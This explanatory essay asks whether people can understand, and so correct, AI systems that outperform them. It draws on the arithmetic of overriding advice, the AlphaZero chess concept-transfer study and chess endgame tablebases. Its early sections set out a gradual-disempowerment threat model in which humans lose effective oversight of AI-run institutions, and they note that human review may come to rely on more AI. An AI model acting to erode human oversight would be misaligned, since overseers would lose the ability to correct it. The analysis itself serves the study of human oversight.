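# Whether superhuman AI systems can convey their understanding to human decision-makers

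## What counts as understanding a system that outperforms its overseers

Some AI systems are superhuman at a particular task, meaning that they reliably outperform the best human experts at it. They need not be superhuman at anything else. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster, for example, cannot diagnose a disease. People often keep the final say over such systems. A doctor who receives a recommended treatment, or an analyst who receives a forecast, has to decide whether to act on it. The system is usually right, but the person responsible for catching its errors is worse at the task than it is. What would that person need to understand to know when to reject the advice?

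*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that imperfect human experts, for instance in medical diagnostics, oversee many AI systems designed to improve on those same experts' decisions. Lawmakers still like to require human oversight, although research on whether it works has given mixed results.

### Influence without judgement

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system disobeying anyone. Economies and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, that dependence weakens, and firms and governments that insist on close human supervision lose out to competitors. Voting and regulation remain, but they work only if people can judge what they are voting on and regulating. AI decisions may be too complex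 for meaningful human review, and the review may itself rely on more AI. Each system could then meet its operators' goals while the whole drifted away from what people want, which is why the paper calls aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient". Among other remedies, it proposes requiring that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable to people. The argument is mostly about incentives, but understanding is a serious part of it because people who cannot judge outcomes have no basis for redirecting even an obedient system.

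*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the scenario's mechanisms. In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter doubted that the failure could happen at all if developers could align each AI with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Another participant gave the optimistic reasoning that people do not want bad outcomes, so they will ask the AI what is going to happen, hear that it is bad, and ask what to do about it. The same participant then worried that some people would rather not ask, and that an AI that respects their preferences will respect that one too. Asking also helps only if the person can solve the original problem of telling a good answer from a bad one.

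People do not need to understand everything they use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires that people be able in practice, through institutions, to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements behind them, but not that anyone understand every component. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly holds that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS has not lost power over their life. Losing a skill matters when the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their own values.

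### Four tests

Navigation also shows that "understanding" can mean many different things. Suppose a driver is using a satellite navigation device in her own town, and it routes her off the ring road and down a lane behind the station.

- Following: she sees the stationary traffic on the ring road and realises why the lane was a good choice.
- Applying: a week later, without the device, she meets a jam somewhere else and finds a back street of the same kind.
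- Predicting: she can say, before switching the device on, which route it will show at five o'clock on a Friday.
- Correcting: she notices that today's route crosses a bridge that closed this morning, and takes a better one.

The driver could pass any of these tests and fail the others. She might follow every route after the fact and still drive up to the closed bridge. She might predict that the device will send her over the bridge without knowing that the bridge is closed. A pedestrian who has seen the barrier can correct this route even if he has never used such a device, so correcting does not necessarily build on following.

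Two levels of understanding follow from the tests. People understand a system well enough to admire it when they pass the test of following, and perhaps the test of applying, but cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones. They understand it well enough to correct it when they can tell its errors from its successes reliably enough that overriding it, meaning replacing its recommendation with another, improves outcomes. The second standard applies to a record over many cases, so the pedestrian's one lucky sighting would not meet it.

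Philosophers draw a related distinction between knowing that something is so and understanding why. *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, by Grimm, uses the example of an eclipse. A person can know that it occurred without understanding why, and on a view that goes back at least to Aristotle, that person lacks knowledge of the cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Alison Hills requires more than this. She holds that a person can accept an explanation on someone else's word and still have only a dim sense of how its parts connect. To understand it, the person needs "cognitive control", the ability to work with the connection and draw new inferences from it, which is close to the test of applying. A car mechanic who understands engines, for example, can make sense of one she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the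 rest.

Philosophers disagree about whether one party can simply hand this ability to another. If I tell you that the train leaves at 4:15, you now know it, but Myles Burnyeat denied that understanding passes from speaker to hearer in the same way. Grimm has replied that it sometimes does. If you ask why I am late and I answer "traffic", you understand at once because you already have the concepts needed to make sense of the answer. It is an open question whether people have the concepts needed to make sense of a superhuman system's answers. Some of what such a system can do may also be tacit knowledge, which its holder can show in performance but cannot put into words or rules.

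People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine understanding, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by the psychologist Frank Keil on people who believe they know how a helicopter achieves lift but are badly wrong. So when people say they followed an AI system's explanation, that is weak evidence even that they followed it. Asking them to solve a new problem is a better check.

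The philosophical accounts mostly concern understanding a subject, such as engines or eclipses. Overriding a system also requires knowing where that system goes wrong, and a person can have either kind of understanding without the other. A chess player may learn a great deal about chess from a program and be no better at noticing the program's mistakes. An operator who knows only that a camera-based system fails in fog may correct it usefully with hardly any idea of how it works.

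### When overriding helps

Researchers who study human-AI decisions distinguish over-reliance, which is accepting a system's advice when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting its advice when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called the two errors misuse and disuse of automation. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance depends on discrimination, meaning that a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and must act on the difference. Raising or lowering trust in all of the system's advice does not achieve this.

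Studies count over-reliance and under-reliance differently. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. If the person and the system make the same mistake from the start, this measure can't show whether the person relied on the system. Such shared mistakes are a concern when the system is much more capable than the person, because it will often err on questions that people also get wrong. Denominators can also differ within a study. In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), under-reliance was 3.9% of the opportunities for help, while over-reliance was 1.7% of the occasions when the humans were initially correct. These are averages, and under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer.

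The usual hope for such teams is complementary performance, meaning that the human and the AI together do better than either does alone. Whether an override contributes to that is a matter of arithmetic. Let the system be right with probability a. Let h be the share of its errors that the person replaces with right answers, and f the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. Accuracy after the person has intervened is

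a − f·a + h(1 − a),

so overriding raises accuracy only if

h(1 − a) > f·a.

A system that is right in 95% of 1,000 cases gives 950 right answers and makes 50 errors. A person with h = 0.6 fixes 30 of the errors. If she also has f = 0.05, she spoils about 48 of the right answers, even though she leaves 95% of them alone. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%. About 78 of her overrides change whether the answer is right, and fewer than two in five of those change it for the better.

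To break even, she would have to reduce f to about 3.2%. Better systems require a lower f, as the following figures show for a person who always fixes 60% of the errors.

| System accuracy (a) | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors fixed at h = 0.6 | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 150 | 20% |
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.06% |

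Meehl and Rosen (1955) applied the same logic to psychological tests in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*: a test is worth using only if it yields more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone. Here, the system's own accuracy is the base rate and the human's judgement is the test.

An error counts toward h only if the person replaces it with the right answer, since replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't improve accuracy. If there are only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one identifies the right one. Most real decisions have many possible answers, and a person who spots 80% of the errors but finds the right alternative for only three-quarters of those has h = 0.6.

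In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment whose results fit the formula. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. A language model had answered the questions beforehand, and each person's set included exactly three that it had answered correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and they could question it for as long as they liked. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by accepting its original answers.

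The model's original answers included 192 errors, and participants ended up with the right answer in 72 of those cases. That makes h about 0.38 and the break-even f 12.5%. The overall score implies that participants went wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly, an f of about 18%. The count of 72 also slightly overstates their success, because in 20 of those conversations the model itself came round to the right answer. In 40, the participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or did both. The model was from the old GPT-3.5 generation and was not superhuman, but the arithmetic requires only that it be better than these judges at these questions, which it was.

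Nor does the result look like an oddity. Recchia and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments, in which human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Where the AI outperformed the humans, adding the humans typically made things worse; where the humans outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. (Among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no overall effect in either direction.)

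Whether people can improve their record by being more careful depends on whether care makes them better at telling errors from correct answers or only more suspicious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because of a poor interface, too little time or too little training. In such a task, a person who only becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also raises more false alarms, so h and f go up together. Only better discrimination raises h without raising f. Resolving to be sceptical therefore doesn't turn someone who admires a system's answers into someone who can correct them, because the admirer is still guessing which answers to doubt.

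As systems improve, h may also fall, because the easy errors disappear first. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment with more hopeful results and concluded that the participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not. People can do well enough for a while by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest, but as models learn more, there are fewer questions on which people know something the model doesn't.

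A sensible person will override a better system less and less often, and the system's track record will justify this. Choices that are each sensible can therefore lead to the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how this happens with a single user. As the user questions the advice less, a system that only gives advice is in effect making more of the decisions. Testing before launch whether any single answer could do serious harm misses this, because the user's habit of deferring grows after launch.

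### When the mistakes have different costs

Counting right and wrong answers treats every mistake as equally bad, and often they are not. Let L be the cost of letting a wrong answer stand, and S the cost of spoiling a right one. Overriding is then worthwhile if

h(1 − a)·L > f·a·S.

In the 95% example, the person who fixed 30 errors and spoiled about 48 right answers does more good than harm if L is more than about 1.6 times S.

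When catastrophes are rare but very costly, an overseer can be worth having even if most of his interventions are false alarms. Suppose a system runs a chemical plant and makes 10,000 decisions, one of which would cause a $10 million explosion. An operator can halt the process at a cost of $1,000. He has a 60% chance of halting the dangerous decision, and he needlessly halts 5% of the safe ones. He will raise about 500 false alarms to prevent at most one explosion, which is a poor record if we only count right and wrong decisions. But those false alarms cost about $500,000, and he prevents an expected $6 million in damage.

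He still gains only because he can tell bad decisions from good ones better than chance. If he halted 5% of all decisions at random, he would save about $500,000 in expectation and spend the same amount. The example also assumes that halting is cheap and safe. That may be true of stopping a plant for an hour, but it usually isn't true of stopping a surgical operation halfway through, where a false alarm may itself be a catastrophe.

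Nobody would know the plant operator's h. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous, years might pass before he had faced enough dangerous ones to show whether he catches 60% or 6% of them. To measure h and f, someone has to find out afterwards, in many cases, who was right.

Games, proofs, clinics and forecasts make useful cases because people can often check the answers. A chess game has a result, and for positions with few pieces a database gives the result of perfect play. Researchers who taught concepts from the program AlphaZero to four grandmasters could check the grandmasters' moves on new positions. Software can check every step of a suitably written proof. In a clinic, a biopsy or the later course of the illness may settle a diagnosis, although a doctor who rejects a treatment seldom learns what it would have done. A forecast proves right or wrong when the event happens or the deadline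 passes. By contrast, a minister who takes an AI system's advice on pension reform may wait twenty years for the effects, and even then nobody can run the other policy to compare.

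## AlphaZero's chess concepts taught to four grandmasters

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the program AlphaZero to learn board games by playing against itself. It became superhuman at chess without seeing any human games or being programmed with advice about strategy. Earlier engines, such as the Deep Blue that played Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, relied on knowledge that experts had written into them. AlphaZero's chess knowledge did not come from people, so the program offers a fairly clean test of whether people can learn from a superhuman AI.

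AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in a position and gives a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of how the game will end. The search explores moves and replies, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches, and then selects a move. During training, AlphaZero plays itself repeatedly, and each round adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search selected and the results of the games. The improved network strengthens the search, which then produces better moves for the network to learn from.

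McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts that chess players already use. As the network processes a position, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took positions from human games and calculated the value of a familiar concept for each one, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that value, and tested it on positions they had not used to fit it. The probes predicted many concepts well. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. During training, the weights for the pieces settled close to the values that beginners learn.

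A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that AlphaZero uses it. Probes can also find only concepts that somebody has defined. The network computed most of the familiar concepts in its earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to extract patterns from the later layers, but could not explain most of them. They ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and "learn something new".

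### Finding concepts that nobody had named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps whoever has it to solve a task and contains no irrelevant information. They wanted concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, so they could not start from a list of human chess terms.

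They began instead with two versions of AlphaZero, one of them 75 points stronger on chess's Elo rating scale, which means it should score about 61% in a match against the other. Where the two versions chose different moves, the difference probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training, and therefore something fairly advanced.

In each such position the tree search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that is stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected ones, since such a pattern might be the reason for the plan. They write the pattern as a vector v, which is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations t moves into a rejected line. They look for the v with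 the smallest total weight, ignoring minus signs, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot means multiplying each weight by its activation and adding the products. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) scores the preferred line at 5 and the rejected line at 3, so it meets the condition using only one of the three activations. One layer the researchers searched has 16,384 activations, and the vector has to meet the condition at every step and against several rejected lines that branch off at different points. Extra rejected lines make it less likely that the vector reflects noise or a mixture of several ideas.

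Keeping the total weight small pushes most of the weights to zero, and the resulting sparse vector leaves out irrelevant information. The problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall. The researchers reverse the inequality for plans that are good because they prevent something. They ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

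The result is a long, unlabeled list of numbers. To find out what it represents, the researchers search for other positions that satisfy the same inequalities and call these positions prototypes. In one prototype, White is attacking the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on the h-file. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but according to Schut and colleagues, it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

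### Testing the concepts on a machine first

Many of these vectors were unsuitable for teaching because they applied to only one position or represented things that players already know. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each concept to a machine before they showed it to a person. They used a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that had learned chess but not the concept, choosing the same best move as the finished program on less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this version to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and tested it on others that it had not seen.

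The researchers also trained pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which improved them much less. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a pupil could play a concept's positions as well as a version of AlphaZero with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This teachability filter, which also required that the pupil not already know the concept, removed 97.6% of the candidates.

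The next filter was for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted how many independent directions each set of activations covered. In layer 19, at the end of the network's main trunk, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The researchers then tried to reconstruct each concept vector from each set of directions separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many directions were used, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 passed the teachability filter and 17 or 18 passed both.

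A concept can pass the novelty filter even if a person has already thought of it. The filter compares AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, and grandmasters know things that they seldom get a chance to play. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage, but argue that it can still be new in the kinds of position where it applies.

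### The lessons

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was already familiar with AlphaZero, having analysed its games for the paper he co-wrote with McGrath and colleagues.

Each player worked from home on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first spent two hours on a set of puzzles, four for each concept, without labels showing which puzzles shared a concept. Then they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, which were lines of moves without written explanations. Finally, they had two hours for new puzzles on the same concepts. They wrote down their reasoning as they went, and a right move with the wrong reasoning counted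 as wrong.

All four did better after the lesson. The published scores are anonymous.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The four grandmasters together solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. (The 7 of 15 in the last row may be a misprint for 7 of 16, which better fits the fourth player's gain of 6 percentage points in the 2025 paper and final score of 44% in the preprint. The total after the lesson would then be 24 of 52.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

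### A pawn on h6

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the puzzles the grandmaster missed, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5. Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. White seems to have gained nothing and given Black a free pawn move.

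AlphaZero's odd bishop move gets Black's pawn from h7 to h6, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. White can then give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because the black king is vulnerable, but loses if the pawn is still on h7.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, and a long line follows in which White eventually sacrifices the pawn in front of its own king by pushing it. The grandmaster passed the test of following by explaining the queen move well after seeing the line. The move stops a black knight from reaching a good square, defends a pawn and prepares the later pawn push, which the grandmaster called "not natural".

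What the two puzzles have in common is harder to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that both use tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often while improving White's own pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the concept and admit that the link between the examples may not be immediately clear. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, it was as tacit knowledge picked up from examples.

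Other lessons failed. For one concept described in the preprint by Schut and colleagues, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, 33.g4, before any teaching, but rejected AlphaZero's 18.a4 in a new puzzle after the lesson. The researchers list overthinking among the possible influences on the scores. A player who has just spent an hour on strange but brilliant moves may well start to distrust good moves that come easily. With only four puzzles before the lesson and four after, a concept's score can also fall by chance.

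### How much they learned

Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small for the results. If scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, in whole puzzles, for a net gain of eleven, the standard error can't be much below 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would usually still count as significant. A cruder check that ignores the size of the changes gives weaker evidence of a gain. If the lessons had no effect, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

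Most of the individual gains are small enough to be luck. The researchers randomly allocated different puzzles to the tests before and after the lesson, so one set could easily have been harder by chance. Even with sets of equal difficulty, a player with a steady 36% chance of solving each puzzle, the average over the whole study, would solve at least two more puzzles in the second set of twelve than in the first roughly a quarter of the time. The rise from 0 to 5 is much harder to explain as luck.

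The test with grandmasters also had no control group. When teaching a machine, the researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions, which showed that the concept itself mattered. A grandmaster who had spent the same hour on random AlphaZero positions might have improved just as much by learning what sort of answer to expect.

Schut and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the lessons primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They answer that top players routinely look for such moves, so they should be less open to priming than weaker players. This is reasonable, but the players still had to work out what these particular puzzles rewarded. By the end of the lesson, each had seen AlphaZero's answers to at least twelve puzzles, and a rule as simple as "don't trust the natural move" might have gained them a point or two.

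A post on the chess site Lichess, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, doubts for another reason how much the players learned about concepts. Strong players often know an idea and see it in a position, but don't play it because they miss a critical move somewhere in the variations. Weighing several ideas against each other is often harder than finding them. On this view, the grandmaster may have missed the bishop move to g5 because AlphaZero calculates better, and the provoked pawn move was familiar all along. (Schut and colleagues agree that provoking a weakness is not a new idea. They locate the novelty in what AlphaZero does with it.)

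The objection about calculation is a good reason not to treat the grandmasters' low scores before the lesson as proof that AlphaZero has concepts people lack. It does less to explain why the scores rose afterwards, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. The rise came from something else, which could be knowledge of the concepts, familiarity with the puzzles, or luck.

The researchers marked a move as right if AlphaZero had chosen it. This is a sensible proxy for good play, given how much stronger AlphaZero is, but it doesn't separate two of the four tests. A player might find the move by applying an idea to a new position, or by predicting what AlphaZero would do without seeing why. Requiring the right reasoning as well as the right move makes it more likely that the player applied the idea, but doesn't rule out a mixture of the two.

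The scores don't show whether the lessons lasted or made anyone better at chess, because the researchers did not retest the players later or look at their tournament results. Records of what professional Go players have learned from AI are better suited to that question because they cover many years of real games. The concepts were also far from a typical sample of AlphaZero's knowledge. The method looks only for knowledge that appears as a simple direction in the activations, and it assumes that a single concept explains each plan. The teachability filter then keeps only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn quickly, which may not be the ones people find easy. The success rate of eight in 13 is therefore weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

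Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one. They spread the players' limited time over many concepts because nobody could know in advance which ones people could learn. They also suggest that players might learn more with unlimited time, or if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A few real cases would be enough to show that transfer is possible, and the player who went from 0 to 5 is the best candidate for one. It is still unknown whether most grandmasters could learn most of these concepts.

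### Work since the study

The study had no control group, but other researchers could run one because Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the human experiment. They could give the lessons to half of a new group of players and have the other half spend an hour on random positions. The rest of the work is harder for outsiders to check. AlphaZero's code and the games behind the study are proprietary, so the researchers could not share them, and they kept the individual players' solutions private.

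The follow-up work has mostly gone in other directions. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) return to explaining moves in words, which the lessons for the grandmasters did without. They score an explanation of a chess move automatically, by whether the motifs it describes carry over to new positions. The language models they tested did badly, often pointing to surface features of the board instead of reusable ideas. Their method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in the continuation after one move but not after another, much as Schut and colleagues compared preferred lines with rejected ones. It nearly tripled the models' average score without further training and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi. A person could in principle apply a motif that carries over to new positions, but an automatic score cannot show that anyone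 has learned it.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess. It examines a different model from AlphaZero, which reaches a rating of 2750 at standard chess but plays closer to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Much of that model's skill evidently depends on familiar arrangements of the pieces. It is unclear whether AlphaZero's concepts depend on them as heavily. If they do, a player who learned the concepts from examples would have the same weakness, and new puzzles from standard chess would not reveal it.

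*Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the methods to networks that imitate human decisions, in an attempt to learn what information human players rely on. The AlphaZero study has also interested people who work on AI safety, some of whom now use related methods to look for concepts inside language models. A LessWrong post, *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, connects the study with Collin Burns's argument that methods needing no human labels should keep working on superhuman systems. According to the post's summary, grandmasters can improve their own play by observing AlphaZero's, but the study measured only their agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles.

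### When AlphaZero is the answer key

The grandmasters in the study never had to decide whether AlphaZero's move was a good one, and a player who found a better move would have lost the point. The lessons probably did teach some players to apply some of the concepts, but the scores contain no information about whether anyone could correct AlphaZero. They therefore give no estimate of the override formula's h, the share of a system's errors that a person fixes.

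The puzzle results give a rough idea of how much harm a grandmaster would do by overruling AlphaZero on instinct. Suppose a player replaced AlphaZero's move with his own whenever the two differed. Even after the lesson, the four players failed to match AlphaZero's answer on 27 of 51 puzzles. If AlphaZero was right about nearly all of them, such a player would spoil up to about half of its good moves, whereas the limit for the overseer in the earlier 95% example was only about 3%. This comparison is harsh, because the researchers chose positions where strong play looks strange, and a player who has seen AlphaZero's move may well accept it. But strange-looking moves are also the ones an overseer would be most tempted to override.

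Knowing the concept would not be enough to make those decisions well. The queen sacrifice is good with a black pawn on h6 but loses with the pawn on h7. A player who had learned that AlphaZero sometimes gives up its queen for a long-term attack would admire the sacrifice in both positions. To tell them apart, the player has to calculate accurately what the pawn changes, and calculation is where people are weakest compared with engines.

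In the preprint by Schut and colleagues, the closest anyone came to correcting AlphaZero was one grandmaster's comment that its move 58...g4 was "practically definitely a wrong move". The grandmaster may have meant that AlphaZero had made a mistake, or only that the move would be unwise in a game between humans, who get tired. If the comment meant that AlphaZero was mistaken, AlphaZero's own preference for the move can't be used to refute it. Refuting it would take a stronger engine or, when few enough pieces are left on the board, a database of perfect play.

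## Chess endgame databases and knowledge too complex to learn

An endgame tablebase is a database of perfect chess play that gives the exact result and the best moves for every position with a particular small set of pieces. Anyone can look up any position in a tablebase, whereas researchers can only partly interpret AlphaZero's network. If people still can't learn what a tablebase contains, they fail despite having full access to it.

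### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a tablebase for queen against rook, a program lists every arrangement of the two kings, the queen and the rook, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Suppose White has the queen. The program then works backwards:

1. It marks every position in which White has checkmated Black.
2. It finds every position in which White can move to a marked position, and marks it as a win.
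3. It finds every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to positions marked as wins for White, and marks it as lost for Black.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to mark.

The program does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, whose table the program has already built. It also records how many moves each win takes. An entry of 23 means White has a move after which every black reply leads to an entry of 22 or less.

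The table's only justification for any answer is that chain of entries leading to checkmate. Like some long machine proofs, the chain is complete but not enlightening. A teacher would talk about confining the enemy king or keeping the queen at a safe distance, but the program built the table without such ideas and recorded none.

The tables are also far too big to memorise. Ken Thompson of Bell Labs computed one for two bishops against a knight. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) lists it at about 121 million positions, including some illegal ones. Looking at each for ten seconds, without sleeping, would take about 38 years.

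Tablebases have overturned accepted chess theory. Most experts thought that two bishops could not generally beat a knight, because the defender could set up a fortress that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. Thompson's table showed that the bishops win anyway. The Miami Herald's *Computer unravels chess knot* (1991) reported that a program by Lewis Stiller, a graduate student, had proved that a rook and bishop beat two knights, contrary to 300 years of theory. Some of the wins in that ending take more than 200 moves, and later tables with seven pieces contain forced checkmates more than 500 moves long.

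A correctly built tablebase is never wrong, so a person has nothing to correct. Real tablebases can contain bugs, but according to Michie and Hayes-Michie, the only known way to validate one is to build another from scratch and compare the two. That can expose an error without anyone understanding the ending. Tablebases are therefore better evidence about the other three tests, which are whether people can follow, apply and predict knowledge that is entirely open to them.

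### Browne's two games with the queen

In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played queen against rook against Belle, a Bell Labs chess program equipped with Thompson's tablebase for the ending. Browne had the queen, which should win, but under the fifty-move rule he had to capture something within 50 moves or the game would be a draw. DavidMMIX reports in the Chess.com post *Browne v Belle* that Browne conceded the draw in the first game after 45 moves.

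They arranged a rematch, for which Browne prepared better. According to the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, Browne won the rook on move 50, the last move the rule allowed. Perfect play never needs more than 31 moves in this ending, so he took at least 19 more than necessary. Over his last 16 moves, he repeatedly used zugzwang, a situation in which a player would be safe if he could pass but must weaken his position by moving. Browne had learned a method that worked against perfect defence, although he had not learned to reproduce the table's moves.

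### Roycroft's two bishops

John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, was a world authority on endgames and a strong player, though not a master. He had learned to win with a rook against a knight, and he played every move perfectly in a test against a tablebase, which showed that a person could master at least one such ending.

For a harder test, he chose two bishops against a knight, and began in October 1984. His paper *Expert Against Oracle*, attached to Michie and Hayes-Michie's report, describes the plan. He would first study the ending with any help except the tablebase, though he could use 12 lines of play already extracted from it, and then take a test. He would then have unlimited access to the tablebase before taking a second test. According to Michie and Hayes-Michie, he could not master the whole ending but achieved at least partial mastery.

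Roycroft had earlier divided one of the longest wins into five phases. In the first, White frees a trapped piece, which may take a dozen moves. Black then retreats into the Kling and Horwitz fortress over about 14 moves, and White drives him out in about eight. The fourth phase, which Roycroft called "characterised at times by excruciating slowness and mystery", takes more than 20 moves. White wins the knight in the fifth, which takes a dozen or so. Roycroft could say what Black is trying to do in the fourth phase and how it ends, but not how White should play it.

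People had occasionally won this ending without a tablebase. In *Brace of bishops*, Keene recalls doing so at a tournament in Alicante in 1975, in a game that lasted 17 hours. But his opponent was human and could make mistakes, so winning against the tablebase's defence is a harder test.

### A 71-move win and three explanations

Queen against two bishops seemed even harder. Roycroft sent a winning line of 71 moves to thirteen chess masters and analysts, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, though some may have been busy.

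The three replies disagreed about the structure of the win. One correspondent saw no special phases, another saw breaks at about moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third saw them at about moves 10 and 43. The third also compared White's queen to a sheepdog driving Black's pieces into a pen. All three agreed that White forces Black's pieces towards the edge or corner while preventing them from forming a fortress.

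The second correspondent doubted that the phases were real. He recognised every manoeuvre he noted, but could find no pattern to tell a player which to use next, and suspected there was none. "To teach, we shall devise patterns, real or imaginary," he wrote. He thought players could manage with invented patterns, as long as these gave them an organised procedure for winning.

This is weak evidence about what masters can learn, because they had one example and no practice against the tablebase, and the second correspondent said more examples would help. Their replies do show how easily experts can explain the same moves in plausible ways that don't match.

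### Knowledge without words, and words without use

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, you can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. Michie and Hayes-Michie found the same problem when engineers tried to copy experts' skills into computers by asking the experts for their rules. Experts usually can't state their rules, though they are usually confident that they can. They teach apprentices mostly through well-chosen examples.

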